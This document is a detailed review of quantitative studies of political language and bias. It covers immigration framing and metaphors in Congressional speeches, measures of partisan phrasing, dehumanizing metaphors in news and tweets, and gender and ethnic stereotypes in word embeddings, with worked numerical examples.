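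A century ago, the parties hardly differed in the frames they used. Over the past two decades, Republicans have more often used the frames of crime, legality, threats, deficiency and a flood or tide, while Democrats have more often used family, victims, contributions and culture. The team recalculated each result leaving out one word at a time and found that none depended on a single word. Both parties use economic words equally. These words are the least distinctive of immigration speeches because "tax" and "budget" are even more common in speeches on other subjects.

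Anyone can inspect a word list, but counting its words shows only that they occur. A speaker who insists that most immigrants aren't criminals still adds to the count for crime. "Crime" and "legality" are also prominent today partly because both sides use the phrases "legal immigrants" and "illegal immigrants".

Before the First World War, speakers framed Chinese immigrants in terms of crime, labor and legality far more than European immigrants, and in terms of culture, contributions, family and victims far less. Sentences about Mexican immigrants in this century differ from those about Europeans in the same ways. The laws under debate may explain part of this similarity. Congress was excluding Chinese laborers then and has more recently been arguing about unauthorized workers from Mexico, so words about labor and legality would come up in both cases whatever the speaker's attitude. However,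 the debates themselves singled out these groups, and whether such restrictive speech is biased is a separate question.

### Measuring metaphors with a missing word

Openly dehumanizing remarks are rare in the Congressional Record. Card and colleagues quote an Indiana congressman who in 1902 described Chinese immigrants as "living in holes and swarming like vermin". Phrases about a flood or flow of immigrants are very common, but most other metaphors are only implied, so a word list would miss them.

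An earlier method by Mendelsohn and colleagues averaged the word embeddings of "rats", "termites", "cockroaches" and similar words, then measured how close a group's name was to that average. It gives each group one score for a whole collection of text, so it can't identify the sentences responsible. Card and colleagues instead score each sentence. They delete the mention of immigrants and use BERT, a masked language model, to estimate how likely each word in its vocabulary is to fill the gap. They then add up the probabilities of words in six categories: animals, cargo, disease, flood or tide, machines, and vermin. Because the mention is deleted, the score doesn't depend on whether the speaker said "refugees" or "aliens".

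One of the paper's examples is "the tendency of ___ to flock together", where the original word might have been "foreigners". The probabilities below are invented.

| Category | Probability of each word | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | birds 0.060, animals 0.020, sheep 0.015, cattle 0.005 | 0.100 |
| Vermin | rats 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Cargo | goods 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Flood or tide | waters 0.001 | 0.001 |
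| Disease, machines | all close to zero | 0.000 |
| Total | | 0.104 |

The rest of the probability goes to words such as "people" and "men". To compare parties, the researchers average the totals over all mentions by each party. Suppose Republicans have three mentions, scoring 0.104, 0.003 and 0.001, and Democrats have three scoring 0.060, 0.005 and 0.0025. The averages are 0.036 and 0.0225, and

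log ratio = ln(0.036 / 0.0225) = ln(1.6) ≈ 0.47

A negative value would mean that Democrats scored higher. The actual ratio for the past two decades is also about 1.6, so these words are 60% more probable in the gaps in Republican speeches than in Democratic ones. This difference is relative, and most sentences about immigrants presumably score close to zero for both parties.

In the invented example, removing the highest-scoring sentence on each side would lower the averages to 0.002 for Republicans and 0.00375 for Democrats, so Democrats would score higher. The real comparison covers far more mentions, but an average of raw probabilities can still depend heavily on a few very suggestive sentences. A ratio of 1.6 could mean that Republicans in general use such language somewhat more, or that a few of them use it a great deal.

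The team tested significance by repeatedly shuffling the mentions between the two parties. A gap as large as the real one arose in fewer than one in 1,000 shuffles. But mentions by the same speaker tend to resemble one another, as do utterances from the same police stop, and shuffling mentions individually ignores this.

To check the scores, three of the authors read a sample of sentences with gaps and judged whether an animal word would be plausible in each. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.59, and their ratings correlated at 0.73 with the logarithm of BERT's probabilities, which therefore accounts for about half of the variation in the ratings. This is a good result for a model with no training on the task, but the judges had designed the measure, and the published figures are for animals only. The judges also rated only what the model estimates, whether an animal word would fit. The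 researchers did not test whether listeners would find the sentences degrading.

The score is better evidence about the language used around immigrants than about what a particular speaker thinks of them. The sentence about "the herding" of immigrants into stockades scores highly for animals, but the speaker may have been objecting to how guards treated them. Talk of smuggling people across the border probably raises the score for cargo, because people usually smuggle goods, but the speaker may be literally describing a crime. Some images have also become routine. *When People are Floods* (2025) notes that speakers may use a phrase like "waves of immigration" without being aware of any metaphor.

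The differences by nationality are similar in size to the party difference. The words in the six categories are about 1.4 times as likely for Chinese immigrants as for Europeans in the early period, and about 1.9 times as likely for Mexican immigrants in the past two decades. However, the team found no significant difference between Europeans and Latin American immigrants as a whole. Mentions of other Latin American immigrants must therefore score much lower than mentions of Mexicans, so the result does not extend to all non-European immigrants.

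BERT learned from modern text, so its probabilities are less reliable for old speeches. A phrase that was ordinary in 1890 may seem to suit only animals today. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930, and no model did so fully persuasively. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probabilities they gave to answers, which is close to how Card and colleagues use BERT. Comparing Chinese with European immigrants in the same decades reduces this problem, since outdated phrasing should affect both groups. It does not help with comparisons across the century, so the ratios of 1.4 and 1.9 can't show that such metaphors have become more common.

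## Statistical measures of party language and newer work on metaphor

To measure tone, Card and colleagues first had people label speeches as for or against immigration. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, used no such labels. They asked how easily a listener could tell a speaker's party from the words alone, whatever the subject. Their data are counts of two-word phrases in speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2016. After they cut words to their stems and dropped very common words, procedural phrases and rare phrases, 508,352 different phrases remained, which members used 287 million times in all.

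### Guessing a party from one phrase

Partisanship is the average probability that a listener would assign to a speaker's true party after hearing one phrase. The listener knows how often each party uses every phrase and thinks the two parties equally likely beforehand. If a Republican says the phrase with probability r and a Democrat with probability d, the listener should assign probability r / (r + d) to the speaker being a Republican. Partisanship is 0.5 if the parties speak identically and 1 if they have no phrase in common.

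Suppose members could say only "death tax" or "estate tax", two names for the same tax, and Republicans said "death tax" 60% of the time and Democrats 20%. After hearing "death tax", the listener thinks the speaker is a Republican with probability 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%. After "estate tax", the probability of a Democrat is 0.8 / 1.2 = 67%. Averaged over speakers from both parties, the probability given to the true party is 0.58. (A listener who always named the likelier party would be right 70% of the time, so partisanship is a little different from a rate of correct guesses.)

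Some algebra puts the definition in a form that is easier to interpret:

partisanship = ½ + ¼ × Σ (r − d)² / (r + d)

The sum runs over all phrases. Because the formula squares the difference between the parties, small differences add very little.

### How chance makes parties look different

Estimating r and d by counting how often each party used each phrase can overstate partisanship, because members could choose from an enormous number of phrases and the count for most of them is small. Suppose 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats each say ten phrases, all drawn at random from the same list of 10,000. Both parties are equally likely to use any given phrase, so true partisanship is 0.5. But on average, about 90% of a Republican's phrases will be ones that no Democrat says. The counts would make most phrases look as if only one party uses them, and the estimate of partisanship would be about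 0.95.

The error shrinks as people talk more. With ten times as much speech in this example, the estimate would be about 0.72, and with a hundred times as much, about 0.53. A Congress that said less therefore looks more partisan than one that said more, even if the two are equally partisan.

To see how much this mattered in the real data, Gentzkow and colleagues assigned parties to speakers at random and repeated the calculation. Any partisanship above 0.5 in the shuffled data must be error. The simple estimate was far above 0.5, and it rose and fell over the decades much as the estimate for the real parties did. Leaving out the rarest 99% of phrases did not remove the error. The same test casts doubt on an index that Jensen and colleagues published in 2012, which suggested that party language had been as polarized in the past as it is now. It also casts doubt on Peterson and Spirling's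 2018 study of the British House of Commons, whose own shuffling tests showed partisanship changing over time even when speech had nothing to do with party.

Gentzkow and colleagues corrected the error in two ways. One is to leave each speaker out when judging what that speaker's phrases reveal about party. The listener learns only from what everybody else said and ignores phrases that nobody else used. In the example above, if one other person used the same phrase, that person is about as likely to be a Democrat as a Republican, so the listener leans the wrong way as often as the right way and the average comes out close to 0.5.

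The other correction, which they prefer, fits a model to the counts and penalizes party differences. Each phrase gets a score for each speaker:

u = popularity of the phrase + effects of the speaker's characteristics + φ (for Republicans only)

The probability of saying a phrase is eᵘ for that phrase divided by the sum of eᵘ over all phrases. The model controls for the speaker's state, region, gender and chamber, and for whether the speaker's party has the majority. Without these controls, Southern expressions would count as Republican in a period when most Southern members were Republicans. The fitting procedure minimizes the model's misfit plus λ × |φ|, where φ is the effect of party on the phrase's use and λ sets the size of the penalty. If three Republicans and no Democrats used a phrase, a nonzero φ would probably improve the fit by less than it added to the penalty, so φ stays at zero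 and the phrase counts as neutral.

With either correction, the estimate for randomly assigned parties stays close to 0.5 throughout. Gentzkow and colleagues also learned the phrases from four-fifths of the speakers and tested them on the rest. This test showed that the simple estimate had greatly overstated how well a listener could do, while the corrected estimates held up. The leave-out estimate is probably still slightly too high, and the penalized estimate slightly too low.

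### A flat century and then a sharp rise

The simple estimate shows party language as much more partisan in the past than it is today, but the corrected estimates show only slight partisanship for more than a century, followed by a steep rise from the early 1990s. One phrase reveals very little about a speaker's party, so Gentzkow and colleagues also calculated what a listener would learn from a one-minute speech, which contains about 33 of their phrases. The listener would give the speaker's true party a probability of 54% in 1873–75, 57% in 1989–90 and 73% in 2007–09.

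The parties diverged mainly in how they talked about the same subjects. The researchers sorted phrases into 22 topics and found that a speaker's choice of topic revealed much less about their party than their choice of phrases within it. The parties' language diverged most on immigration, crime and religion. In 2007–08, by the researchers' estimates, Republicans said "illegal immigration" 34 times per 100,000 phrases and Democrats 7 times, so someone who heard it would have been 83% sure that the speaker was a Republican.

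However, a phrase can identify a party without expressing any view. The most Democratic phrase of the same Congress was "dog coalition", almost certainly a reference to the Blue Dog Coalition, a group of conservative Democrats. Democrats used it 90 times per 100,000 phrases and Republicans never did. By the formula above, it added about five times as much to partisanship as "illegal immigration" did. The measure is therefore a poor guide to how far apart the parties are in opinion. Party differences in voting also have a different history from those in language. The parties voted about as differently in the late 19th century as they do now, came closer together by the middle of the 20th, and have moved apart since about 1950. Members who vote more conservatively tend to use more Republican language (a correlation of 0.54), but among members of the same party the correlation is only 0.13.

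Gentzkow and colleagues suspect that professional message-testing caused much of the rise. The rise began around the 1994 election, when Newt Gingrich led the Republicans to a House majority with a platform called the Contract with America. The consultant Frank Luntz had tested its wording on focus groups, who turned dials to show their reactions. Democrats later tried to copy the method. A small minority of phrases accounts for the increase, as one would expect if parties were spreading chosen slogans. Television coverage of the House began in 1979 and of the Senate in 1986, too early to be the immediate cause, though it may have made slogans more worthwhile. The timing is suggestive, but a single country's history cannot easily provide further evidence for this explanation.

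Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün (2022), in *Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches*, reached nearly the same date with a model given no party information. It gives each senator a position on a single line and each phrase a weight within each topic. A senator at position 1 uses a phrase with weight 0.5 about 1.65 times (e^0.5) as often as a neutral senator, and one at −1 uses it about 0.61 times as often. In 614,613 Senate speeches from 1981 to 2017, Democrats and Republicans had similar average positions until the early 1990s. The gap then widened quickly, peaked around 2010 and narrowed slightly.

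This is useful support, but it comes from the same digitized record. The flat period is also ambiguous because the model places senators along the line that best separates them, and that line need not reflect party. If region or seniority divided senators' vocabulary more than party did in the 1980s, the parties' averages would look alike on that line even if their language differed in other ways.

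### Finding the words that separate two groups

The partisanship measure gives one number for each Congress. To find out which words account for a difference between two groups, many researchers use the method in *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008). *Fightin' Words* tests the usual methods on Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. Subtracting one party's rate of use from the other's mostly picks out very common words, and ranked "to" as the top Democratic word. Dividing one rate by the other favors rare words. The odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times a Democrat's, compared with 5.4 times for "baby" and its variants. Researchers often delete common words first, but that would also remove "her", which matters a great deal in a debate about abortion.

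Their solution compares the odds of each word, adds some imaginary prior uses, and divides by the uncertainty:

odds = (y + a) / (n + A − y − a)

z = [ln(Republican odds) − ln(Democratic odds)] / √(1/(y_R + a) + 1/(y_D + a))

Here y is the number of times a party used the word, n is the party's total number of words, and a is the number of imaginary uses, which is proportional to how common the word is in Senate speech generally. A is the sum of a over all words. Both parties get the same imaginary uses, so every word's score moves towards no difference between the parties, and the scores of rare words move the most.

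In the invented example below, each party says 100,000 words about immigration. The prior also has 100,000 words, of which 5,000 are "the", 10 are "April" and 10 are "illegal".

| Word | Republican uses | Democratic uses | Difference | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5,200 | 5,000 | 200 | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| April | 7 | 1 | 6 | 7.0 | 1.1 |
| illegal | 120 | 40 | 80 | 3.0 | 5.7 |

Subtraction would rank "the" first, division would rank "April" first, and only z ranks "illegal" first. Without the prior, "the" would have a z of 2.1, just above 1.96, the conventional threshold for a significant difference.

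In the abortion debate, the method identified words about babies and details of the procedure as Republican, and words about women and their right to choose as Democratic. A stricter version that sets most differences to zero found almost no partisan words in senators' speeches congratulating sports teams, as one would hope for a nonpartisan topic.

The z-score measures how sure one can be of a difference, so a tiny difference in a very common word can outrank a large one in a rarer word. It also treats every use of a word as separate evidence, so one senator saying "bankruptcy" forty times produces the same score as forty senators each saying it once. The party associated with a word can also change over time. Monroe and colleagues found that "Iraq", in debates about defense, was fairly neutral before the September 11, 2001 attacks, then became a Republican word, and later a Democratic one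 as the war became unpopular.

### Two dates for the split over immigration

The parties' tone on immigration began to diverge in the late 1970s. Partisanship, which measures differences in phrasing, increased in general after 1990 but, according to Card and colleagues, only after 2000 on immigration. The dates can differ because tone and phrasing can change separately. Two members can take opposite sides on a bill about "illegal immigration" and "border security" while using both phrases equally often, so that only their tone differs. Conversely, one member might say "death tax" and another "estate tax", yet both might vote the same way on it.

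Because the formula squares the difference between the parties, partisanship also rises slowly at first and then faster when that difference grows steadily. Suppose each party chooses between a restrictive phrase and a welcoming one, and Republicans choose the restrictive phrase 55% of the time and Democrats 45%. The gap is 10 points and partisanship is 0.505. If the gap grows to 20, 30 and 40 points over the next three decades, partisanship rises to 0.520, 0.545 and 0.580. A tone score, which is a simple difference between percentages, would rise in a straight line.

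The penalty probably adds to the delay because it sets small differences to zero. Few speeches concern immigration, so most phrases about it are too rare for a modest party difference to show.

These effects could explain a lag of some years, but probably not all of the sudden rise in the 1990s. Republicans and Democrats most likely moved apart first in their positions on immigration, and later also adopted different vocabularies for it. The exact dates are less certain than the order, because measured tone depends on a classifier that is often wrong and measured partisanship depends on how strong a penalty the researchers choose.

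### Party language in other settings

In other parliaments, speech also depends on who is in government. *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (2026) trained a model to identify a speaker's party. Parties that governed together came to sound more alike, while opposition parties came to sound less like them. The model often misclassified members of one governing party as members of its partner. Most members who switched parties spoke differently afterward. A party's recognizable language therefore depends partly on its current role. Gentzkow and colleagues adjusted for this in Congress by including majority status in their model.

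Party vocabulary also transfers poorly from one setting to another. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) took the 1,000 most partisan phrases from speeches in Congress in 2015 and 2016, keeping only those that also occurred in news transcripts. Scores based on these phrases predicted the positions of members of Congress well (a correlation of 0.85 on held-out data) but worked badly on television news. The researchers chose the phrases with a statistic that predates the corrections described above, which could explain part of the failure. But news presenters and members of Congress also do different jobs, and a presenter who says "estate tax" may just be using the tax's official name.

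### Dehumanizing language in newspapers and tweets

Card and colleagues' metaphor scores built on earlier work by Mendelsohn and colleagues, who measured dehumanization in New York Times articles from 1986 to 2015 that mentioned gay and lesbian people. They measured four components taken from social psychology: judging a group very negatively, denying that its members can act or think for themselves, moral disgust, and comparing its members to vermin. For the first, they averaged how pleasant or unpleasant the words in a paragraph were, using ratings for 20,000 words. This can mislead, because "A violently attacked B" is full of unpleasant words but expresses no dislike of B. So they also used a list of 900 verbs, with separate scores for the writer's likely attitude to the subject and to the object. For "attack", the subject scores −0.6 and the object 0.23.

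The newspaper's descriptions became more humanizing over the 30 years, even though the words nearest to "homosexual" in 2015 were still unpleasant. The newspaper's rules probably explain some of this. By 2013 it allowed "homosexual" only for references to sexual activity or clinical orientation, and in quotations and paraphrases. A word used mainly in medical contexts and in quotations from opponents will have unpleasant neighbors, whatever reporters think. The choice of word can still matter. In a 2012 survey experiment that Mendelsohn and colleagues cite, people asked about "homosexual rights" were less supportive than people asked about "gay and lesbian rights".

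In *When People are Floods* (2025), Julia Mendelsohn and Ceren Budak measured seven metaphors for immigrants in 400,000 American tweets about immigration from 2018 and 2019: animals, vermin, parasites, water, commodities, war, and physical pressure on a container. A tweet's score for each metaphor is the sum of two parts. The first is the number of words that a language model lists as metaphorical, divided by the natural logarithm of one plus the tweet's length in words. One water metaphor in a six-word tweet gives 1 / ln 7 = 0.51. The second is the cosine similarity between a vector for the whole tweet and the average vector of sentences such as "they flood in". They used sentences because comparing tweets with the bare word "water" would have picked out tweets about migrants crossing the sea. Unlike Card and colleagues' method, this one also works on tweets that never name immigrants.

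To test the scores, the researchers had online workers judge 1,600 tweets, with about eight judgments per tweet. Agreement among the workers was low, with an alpha of 0.32, compared with 0.67 between two of the researchers. Mendelsohn and Budak accept this disagreement as a fact about metaphor and use the share of people who saw one as the target. Given one tweet in which at least 30% of people saw the metaphor and one in which fewer did, the scores ranked the first higher 73% of the time. With a 70% cutoff, this rose to 85%. The scores are therefore good at finding obvious metaphors but weaker on subtle ones, which are the main reason to use a computer.

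Conservative authors scored higher than liberal ones on all seven metaphors, most clearly for war and water and least clearly for the three creature metaphors (animal, vermin and parasite). More extreme conservatives scored higher than moderate ones on every metaphor. More extreme liberals used water and commodity metaphors less than moderate liberals did, but used the creature metaphors more. The creature metaphors were also associated with more retweets, especially for liberal authors.

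When Mendelsohn and Budak read the highest-scoring liberal tweets, they found people lamenting that the authorities "cage them like animals", quoting conservatives to condemn them, and applying the same kind of image to opponents, as in a tweet calling Melania Trump a "tick". A high score therefore doesn't show contempt for immigrants, as with the sentence about "herding" in Congress. Mendelsohn and Budak suggest that repeating such images may spread them anyway. Experiments on their effects have had mixed results. In one, reading animal metaphors increased support for restricting immigration, while in another, Republicans became more opposed to detention centers after reading dehumanizing language.

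Guedes-Neto and Honeker (2024), in *And Some, I Assume, Are Good People*, studied 492,385 tweets by members of the House during the 2020 election campaign. They scored the 5,565 tweets about immigrants or refugees by counting positive and negative words, on a scale from −1 to 1. The median tweet about immigrants scored 0.36 for Democrats and −0.08 for Republicans, while the median tweet about refugees scored 0.37 for Democrats and 0.40 for Republicans. The similar refugee scores may not reflect agreement between the parties, because Republicans mostly used "refugee" for people who might flee Hong Kong, while Democrats used it for people arriving at the southern border. The refugee result also rests on few tweets, since only 0.05% of Republicans' tweets mentioned refugees.

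The evidence for the gap on immigrants has two weaknesses. Guedes-Neto and Honeker reclassified Democrats' tweets that were negative only because they criticized Trump's policies, but they describe no matching correction for Republicans' tweets. The gap was significant only during the primaries and disappeared during the general election campaign.

Their clearest result is that Republicans mentioned immigrants about equally often whatever their district was like, while the share of Democrats' tweets about immigrants ranged from roughly zero in districts with no Hispanic residents to 3% in districts where at least 85% of residents were Hispanic. If Democrats in Congress follow the same pattern in their speeches, an average over Democratic speeches on immigration overrepresents members whose voters welcome the subject, and could make the party seem more united and more favorable than it is.

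## Word embeddings as a record of stereotypes

The studies of police stops and speeches compare what known speakers said. A word embedding pools the writing of thousands of people and gives each word one vector. These vectors can show which jobs and traits a whole collection of text associates with women or men, or with people of a particular ethnicity, but not who holds a stereotype. Researchers can also train separate vectors on the books of each decade, which makes embeddings one of the few ways to study stereotypes from before anyone surveyed them.

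To do this, researchers measure whether words that don't themselves name a group, such as occupations or adjectives, are closer to the seed words for one group or for the other. (They leave out words like "fireman", which contain the answer.)

### A direction for gender

Subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" gives a vector that points from "she" to "he". The vectors from "woman" to "man" and from "girl" to "boy" point in roughly the same direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues used this shared direction to represent gender, so a word's position along it is a single number that measures how male or female the word's usage is.

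They also had a program complete analogies of the form "she is to he as x is to y", and asked people to judge the results. Ten raters called "midwife is to doctor" biased and one called it appropriate. For "sewing is to carpentry" the counts were nine and two. They wanted to remove such associations from vectors that other programs use. After their correction, more raters called "hostess is to bartender" biased than any other analogy, with eight doing so, and eight still found "hen is to cock" appropriate. Later researchers have more often left the vectors unchanged and treated them as evidence about the text.

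### Two ways to score a word

A toy space with two dimensions shows how the scores work. Let he = (1, 0), she = (0, 1), nurse = (0.6, 0.8) and engineer = (0.8, 0.6). All four arrows have length 1, so the cosine between two of them is just the sum of the entry-by-entry products:

cos(nurse, she) − cos(nurse, he) = 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2

cos(engineer, she) − cos(engineer, he) = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2

Garg and colleagues instead measure the straight-line distance between the tips of the arrows. For "nurse", this gives

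distance to he = √((0.6 − 1)² + (0.8 − 0)²) = √0.80 = 0.894

distance to she = √((0.6 − 0)² + (0.8 − 1)²) = √0.40 = 0.632

relative distance = 0.894 − 0.632 = +0.262

A positive number means that the word is closer to "she". The same calculation for "engineer" gives −0.262. With real data, the researchers average the vectors of 20 words for men (such as "he", "son" and "uncle") and 20 for women, and measure each word's distance to the two averages.

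Relative distance and its cosine version nearly always show a word leaning the same way. When two arrows both have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 × cosine, so a larger cosine always means a shorter distance. In their appendix, Garg and colleagues report that the two scores generally correlate above 0.95.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists often measure unstated associations with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can. Most people are faster when flowers share a response with pleasant words and insects share one with unpleasant words than when the pairings are swapped. Psychologists use this difference in speed to measure the association.

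Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced reaction times with cosines. A preprint from the year before gives the method and word lists in detail: Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. (Caliskan-Islam and Caliskan are the same person.) The association of a word w with two sets of attribute words, A and B, is

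s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

If A is just "she" and B is just "he", this is the cosine difference from the toy example. The test compares two sets of target words, X and Y, and its effect size is

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Suppose X contains "nurse" and "teacher", with associations of 0.2 and 0.1, and Y contains "engineer" and "carpenter", with −0.2 and −0.1. The averages are 0.15 and −0.15, and the standard deviation of all four associations is 0.158, so d = 0.30 / 0.158 = 1.90.

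The effect size d has a maximum of 2, which it reaches whenever all the words in X share one association value and all the words in Y share another, even if the two values are almost the same. It therefore measures how cleanly the two sets separate, and it can be large even when the difference in cosines is tiny.

A permutation test then checks whether chance could have produced the gap. It reassigns the target words to X and Y in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. Four words can be assigned two each to X and Y in only six ways, and only the original assignment gives a gap of 0.30, so the p-value is 1/6, which is unconvincing despite the large d. With eight words in each set, there are 12,870 possible assignments, so the p-value can be as low as 0.00008.

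The researchers ran the test with the word lists from the original psychological studies, on vectors that others had trained on 840 billion words of web text. The table compares the effect sizes.

| Association | People tested | Effect in people | Effect in vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 32 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 32 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
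| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 26 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 38,797 | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male words with mathematics, female words with arts | 28,108 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Male words with science, female words with arts | 83 | 1.47 | 1.24 |

All six associations run in the same direction in the vectors as in people, and the researchers got similar results with vectors trained on Google News. The sizes differ, however. The association between gender and career is the weakest of the six in people but the strongest in the vectors, and the rank correlation between the two columns is about zero. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers directly, because the standard deviation describes differences between people in a psychological test and differences between words here. The match is therefore evidence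 of which associations exist in text, but not of how strong they are. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) casts more doubt on the test itself, citing a 2019 proof that it systematically overestimates bias.

The researchers also tried to connect the vectors to behavior. In a 2004 field experiment, economists sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers and found that those with European American names were 50% more likely to lead to an interview. In the vectors, the same names were closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the list of pleasant words. But this only repeats the result for names in the table with a different list of names. It shows that the text and the employers' decisions were biased in the same direction, but not whether employers learned their preference from language.

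Caliskan and her co-authors raise the possibility that people absorb prejudices simply by learning a language, and propose that researchers check for this before looking for other explanations. The associations in word embeddings can also pass into software. A program that rated film reviews by adding up pleasantness scores computed from each word's vector would give a sentence a lower score if it contained an African American name instead of a European American one.

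Researchers now also study implicit bias in large language models. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, as its title indicates, that letting a model reason before it answers reduces such bias only selectively. A model's answers depend on its later training and instructions as well as the text it learned from, so they are less direct evidence about that text than word vectors are.

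### Occupations and the census

Occupations are a good way to check embeddings against the world, because government statistics record who holds which job. Caliskan and her co-authors compared embeddings with 2015 American labor statistics for 50 occupations. They found a correlation of 0.90 between the percentage of women in a job and how strongly the embeddings associated that job with female words. The same comparison for first names that both men and women use gave a correlation of 0.84.

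Garg and colleagues extended the comparison back through the 20th century using nine sets of word vectors, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. Other researchers had trained these vectors on Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English. The corpus is balanced by genre, so a shift from novels to textbooks, for example, should not drive the results.

For the Google News vectors, relative distance and the difference between the shares of women and men in an occupation have an r² of 0.499, so each accounts for about half of the variation in the other. For professional occupations, r² is 0.595. The relationship is also significant in every decade of the historical vectors, but much weaker, with an r² as low as 0.123.

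A study of change needs a given score to mean the same thing in 1920 as in 1980. A single line fitted to all the decades has an r² of 0.236, and giving each decade its own term raises this only to 0.298. The same score therefore corresponds to roughly the same share of women in an occupation whatever the decade. On average, occupations were closer to words for men throughout, but from the 1950s to the 1990s the average score moved steadily towards zero as women took up more of these jobs.

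The fit is weaker for ethnicity. In the Google News vectors, r² is 0.279 for Hispanic surnames and 0.065 for Asian ones. The occupations closest to Asian surnames included "professor", "scientist" and "physicist", while those closest to Hispanic surnames included "housekeeper", "janitor" and "cashier". Both lists resemble familiar stereotypes, but the low r² for Asian surnames means that the Asian list is a poor guide to the jobs Asian Americans actually held.

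### Tracking society or exaggerating it

A correlation between the vectors and census data shows that the vectors track society. If few carpenters are women, writers will use "carpenter" in contexts that resemble those of "he". Caliskan and colleagues call such associations "simply veridical". But a correlation can't test whether text exaggerates the imbalance by making carpenters look even more male than they are.

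Suppose women hold 10%, 50% and 90% of the positions in three occupations. Embeddings trained on one collection of text give the occupations gender scores of −0.04, 0 and +0.04, and embeddings trained on another give them −0.08, 0 and +0.08. Both sets correlate perfectly with the census percentages. The second collection links jobs to gender twice as strongly, but this doesn't show that it exaggerates the link, because nobody knows what score a perfectly accurate text would produce for an occupation with 10% women.

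The census can't show whether writers exaggerated the gender imbalance in occupations, because researchers use it to interpret the scores. In an earlier version of their article, Garg and colleagues fitted a line to the scores and the census data, and found that a score of −0.05 corresponds to an occupation in which about 12% of workers are women. If every writer had exaggerated the imbalance twofold, the score would have been −0.10, and the fitted line would still have translated it into 12%.

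Better evidence comes from the stereotype ratings that Bolukbasi's team collected. These ratings fit the vectors more closely (r² = 0.655) than the census does for the same occupations (0.452). In the earlier version, when the researchers used both to predict the embedding score, the ratings remained significant and the census shares did not. In the published article, occupations that people rated as more female than the census would predict also tended to have vectors that were more female than it would predict, with a correlation of 0.811.

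Garg and colleagues conclude that language is more biased than occupation data can explain. The text certainly reflects something that the census shares leave out, most likely shared stereotypes. But another possible explanation is that the census shares are an imperfect match for the people journalists wrote about. The shares are for American workers in 2015, while the news articles come from a range of earlier years. The researchers also had to merge job titles, so that chemical and electrical engineers both became "engineer". Because of such mismatches, ratings by people who read the news could fit the vectors better than the census shares do, even if the news were accurate.

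Another argument for exaggeration is that in every decade, occupations with equal numbers of men and women were still slightly closer to words for men. (The earlier version of the article, which expressed the census shares differently, had found that such occupations score about zero.) However, zero is not a neutral point on this scale. An average of several arrows is shorter than the arrows themselves, and the more they spread out, the shorter it is. Suppose the average for men's words has length 0.6 and the average for women's words has length 0.7, and an occupation has an average cosine of 0.2 with the words on each list. Its association with gender is zero by the Caliskan formula, but

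distance to men's average = √(1 + 0.36 − 0.40) = 0.980

distance to women's average = √(1 + 0.49 − 0.40) = 1.044

The relative distance is −0.064, which looks like a lean towards men. For comparison, Garg and colleagues report a lean of between 0.002 and 0.021 for balanced occupations in Google News.

It would be more informative to compare the texts and the census in the same unit, such as the share of carpenters who are women in the texts and in the census.

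The same ambiguity affects topics that census data don't cover. In word embeddings trained on New York Times articles from 1988 to 2005, Garg and colleagues found that words for Islam were closer to words such as "terror" and "bomb" than words for Christianity were, and that the gap grew after the attacks on the World Trade Center in 1993 and 2001. Accurate reporting of those attacks and unfair generalizations about Muslims would each produce this result.

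### Adjectives for women and for Asian Americans

No census records stereotypes about character, so Garg and colleagues checked their embedding scores against surveys. They compared the scores of 230 adjectives with how strongly people in 1977 and 1990 had associated each one with men or women. The correlation was significant but weak, with an r² of about 0.1. For stereotypes of Chinese people, they used surveys in which Princeton students had chosen typical traits of ethnic groups in 1933, 1951 and 1969. The r² was 0.146 for the traits' scores and 0.472 for the change in those scores between 1933 and 1969, though the second figure is based on only about a dozen traits. These comparisons are much better evidence for broad trends across many words than for the score of any single word.

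To find when descriptions of women changed, the researchers correlated the gender scores of all the adjectives in each decade with those in every other decade. The decades before 1970 resemble one another, as do the decades after it, and the change between the 1960s and 1970s is the largest between any two neighboring decades (p < 0.0001). The women's movement is a plausible cause because it happened at the same time, but this method can only show when the change occurred.

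Adjectives for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", moved towards women by 0.005 per decade from 1960 to 1990. The researchers calculated that at that rate these words would be equally close to women and men a little after 2020, which implies that about half of the 1960 gap had closed by 1990. The association between women and adjectives for physical appearance did not change significantly over the same period.

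| Decade | Adjectives closest to women | Adjectives closest to Asian surnames |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | charming, placid, delicate, passionate, sweet | irresponsible, envious, barbaric, aggressive, transparent |
| 1950 | delicate, sweet, charming, transparent, placid | disorganized, outrageous, pompous, unstable, effeminate |
| 1990 | maternal, morbid, artificial, physical, caring | inhibited, passive, dissolute, haughty, complacent |

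An adjective can be close to a group because writers use it to describe members of the group, or because it belongs to a subject in which the group often comes up. The second reason may explain why the lists for women include "maternal", "morbid" and "artificial", which hardly form a single stereotype. Books of the 1990s discuss pregnancy and medicine, including artificial insemination.

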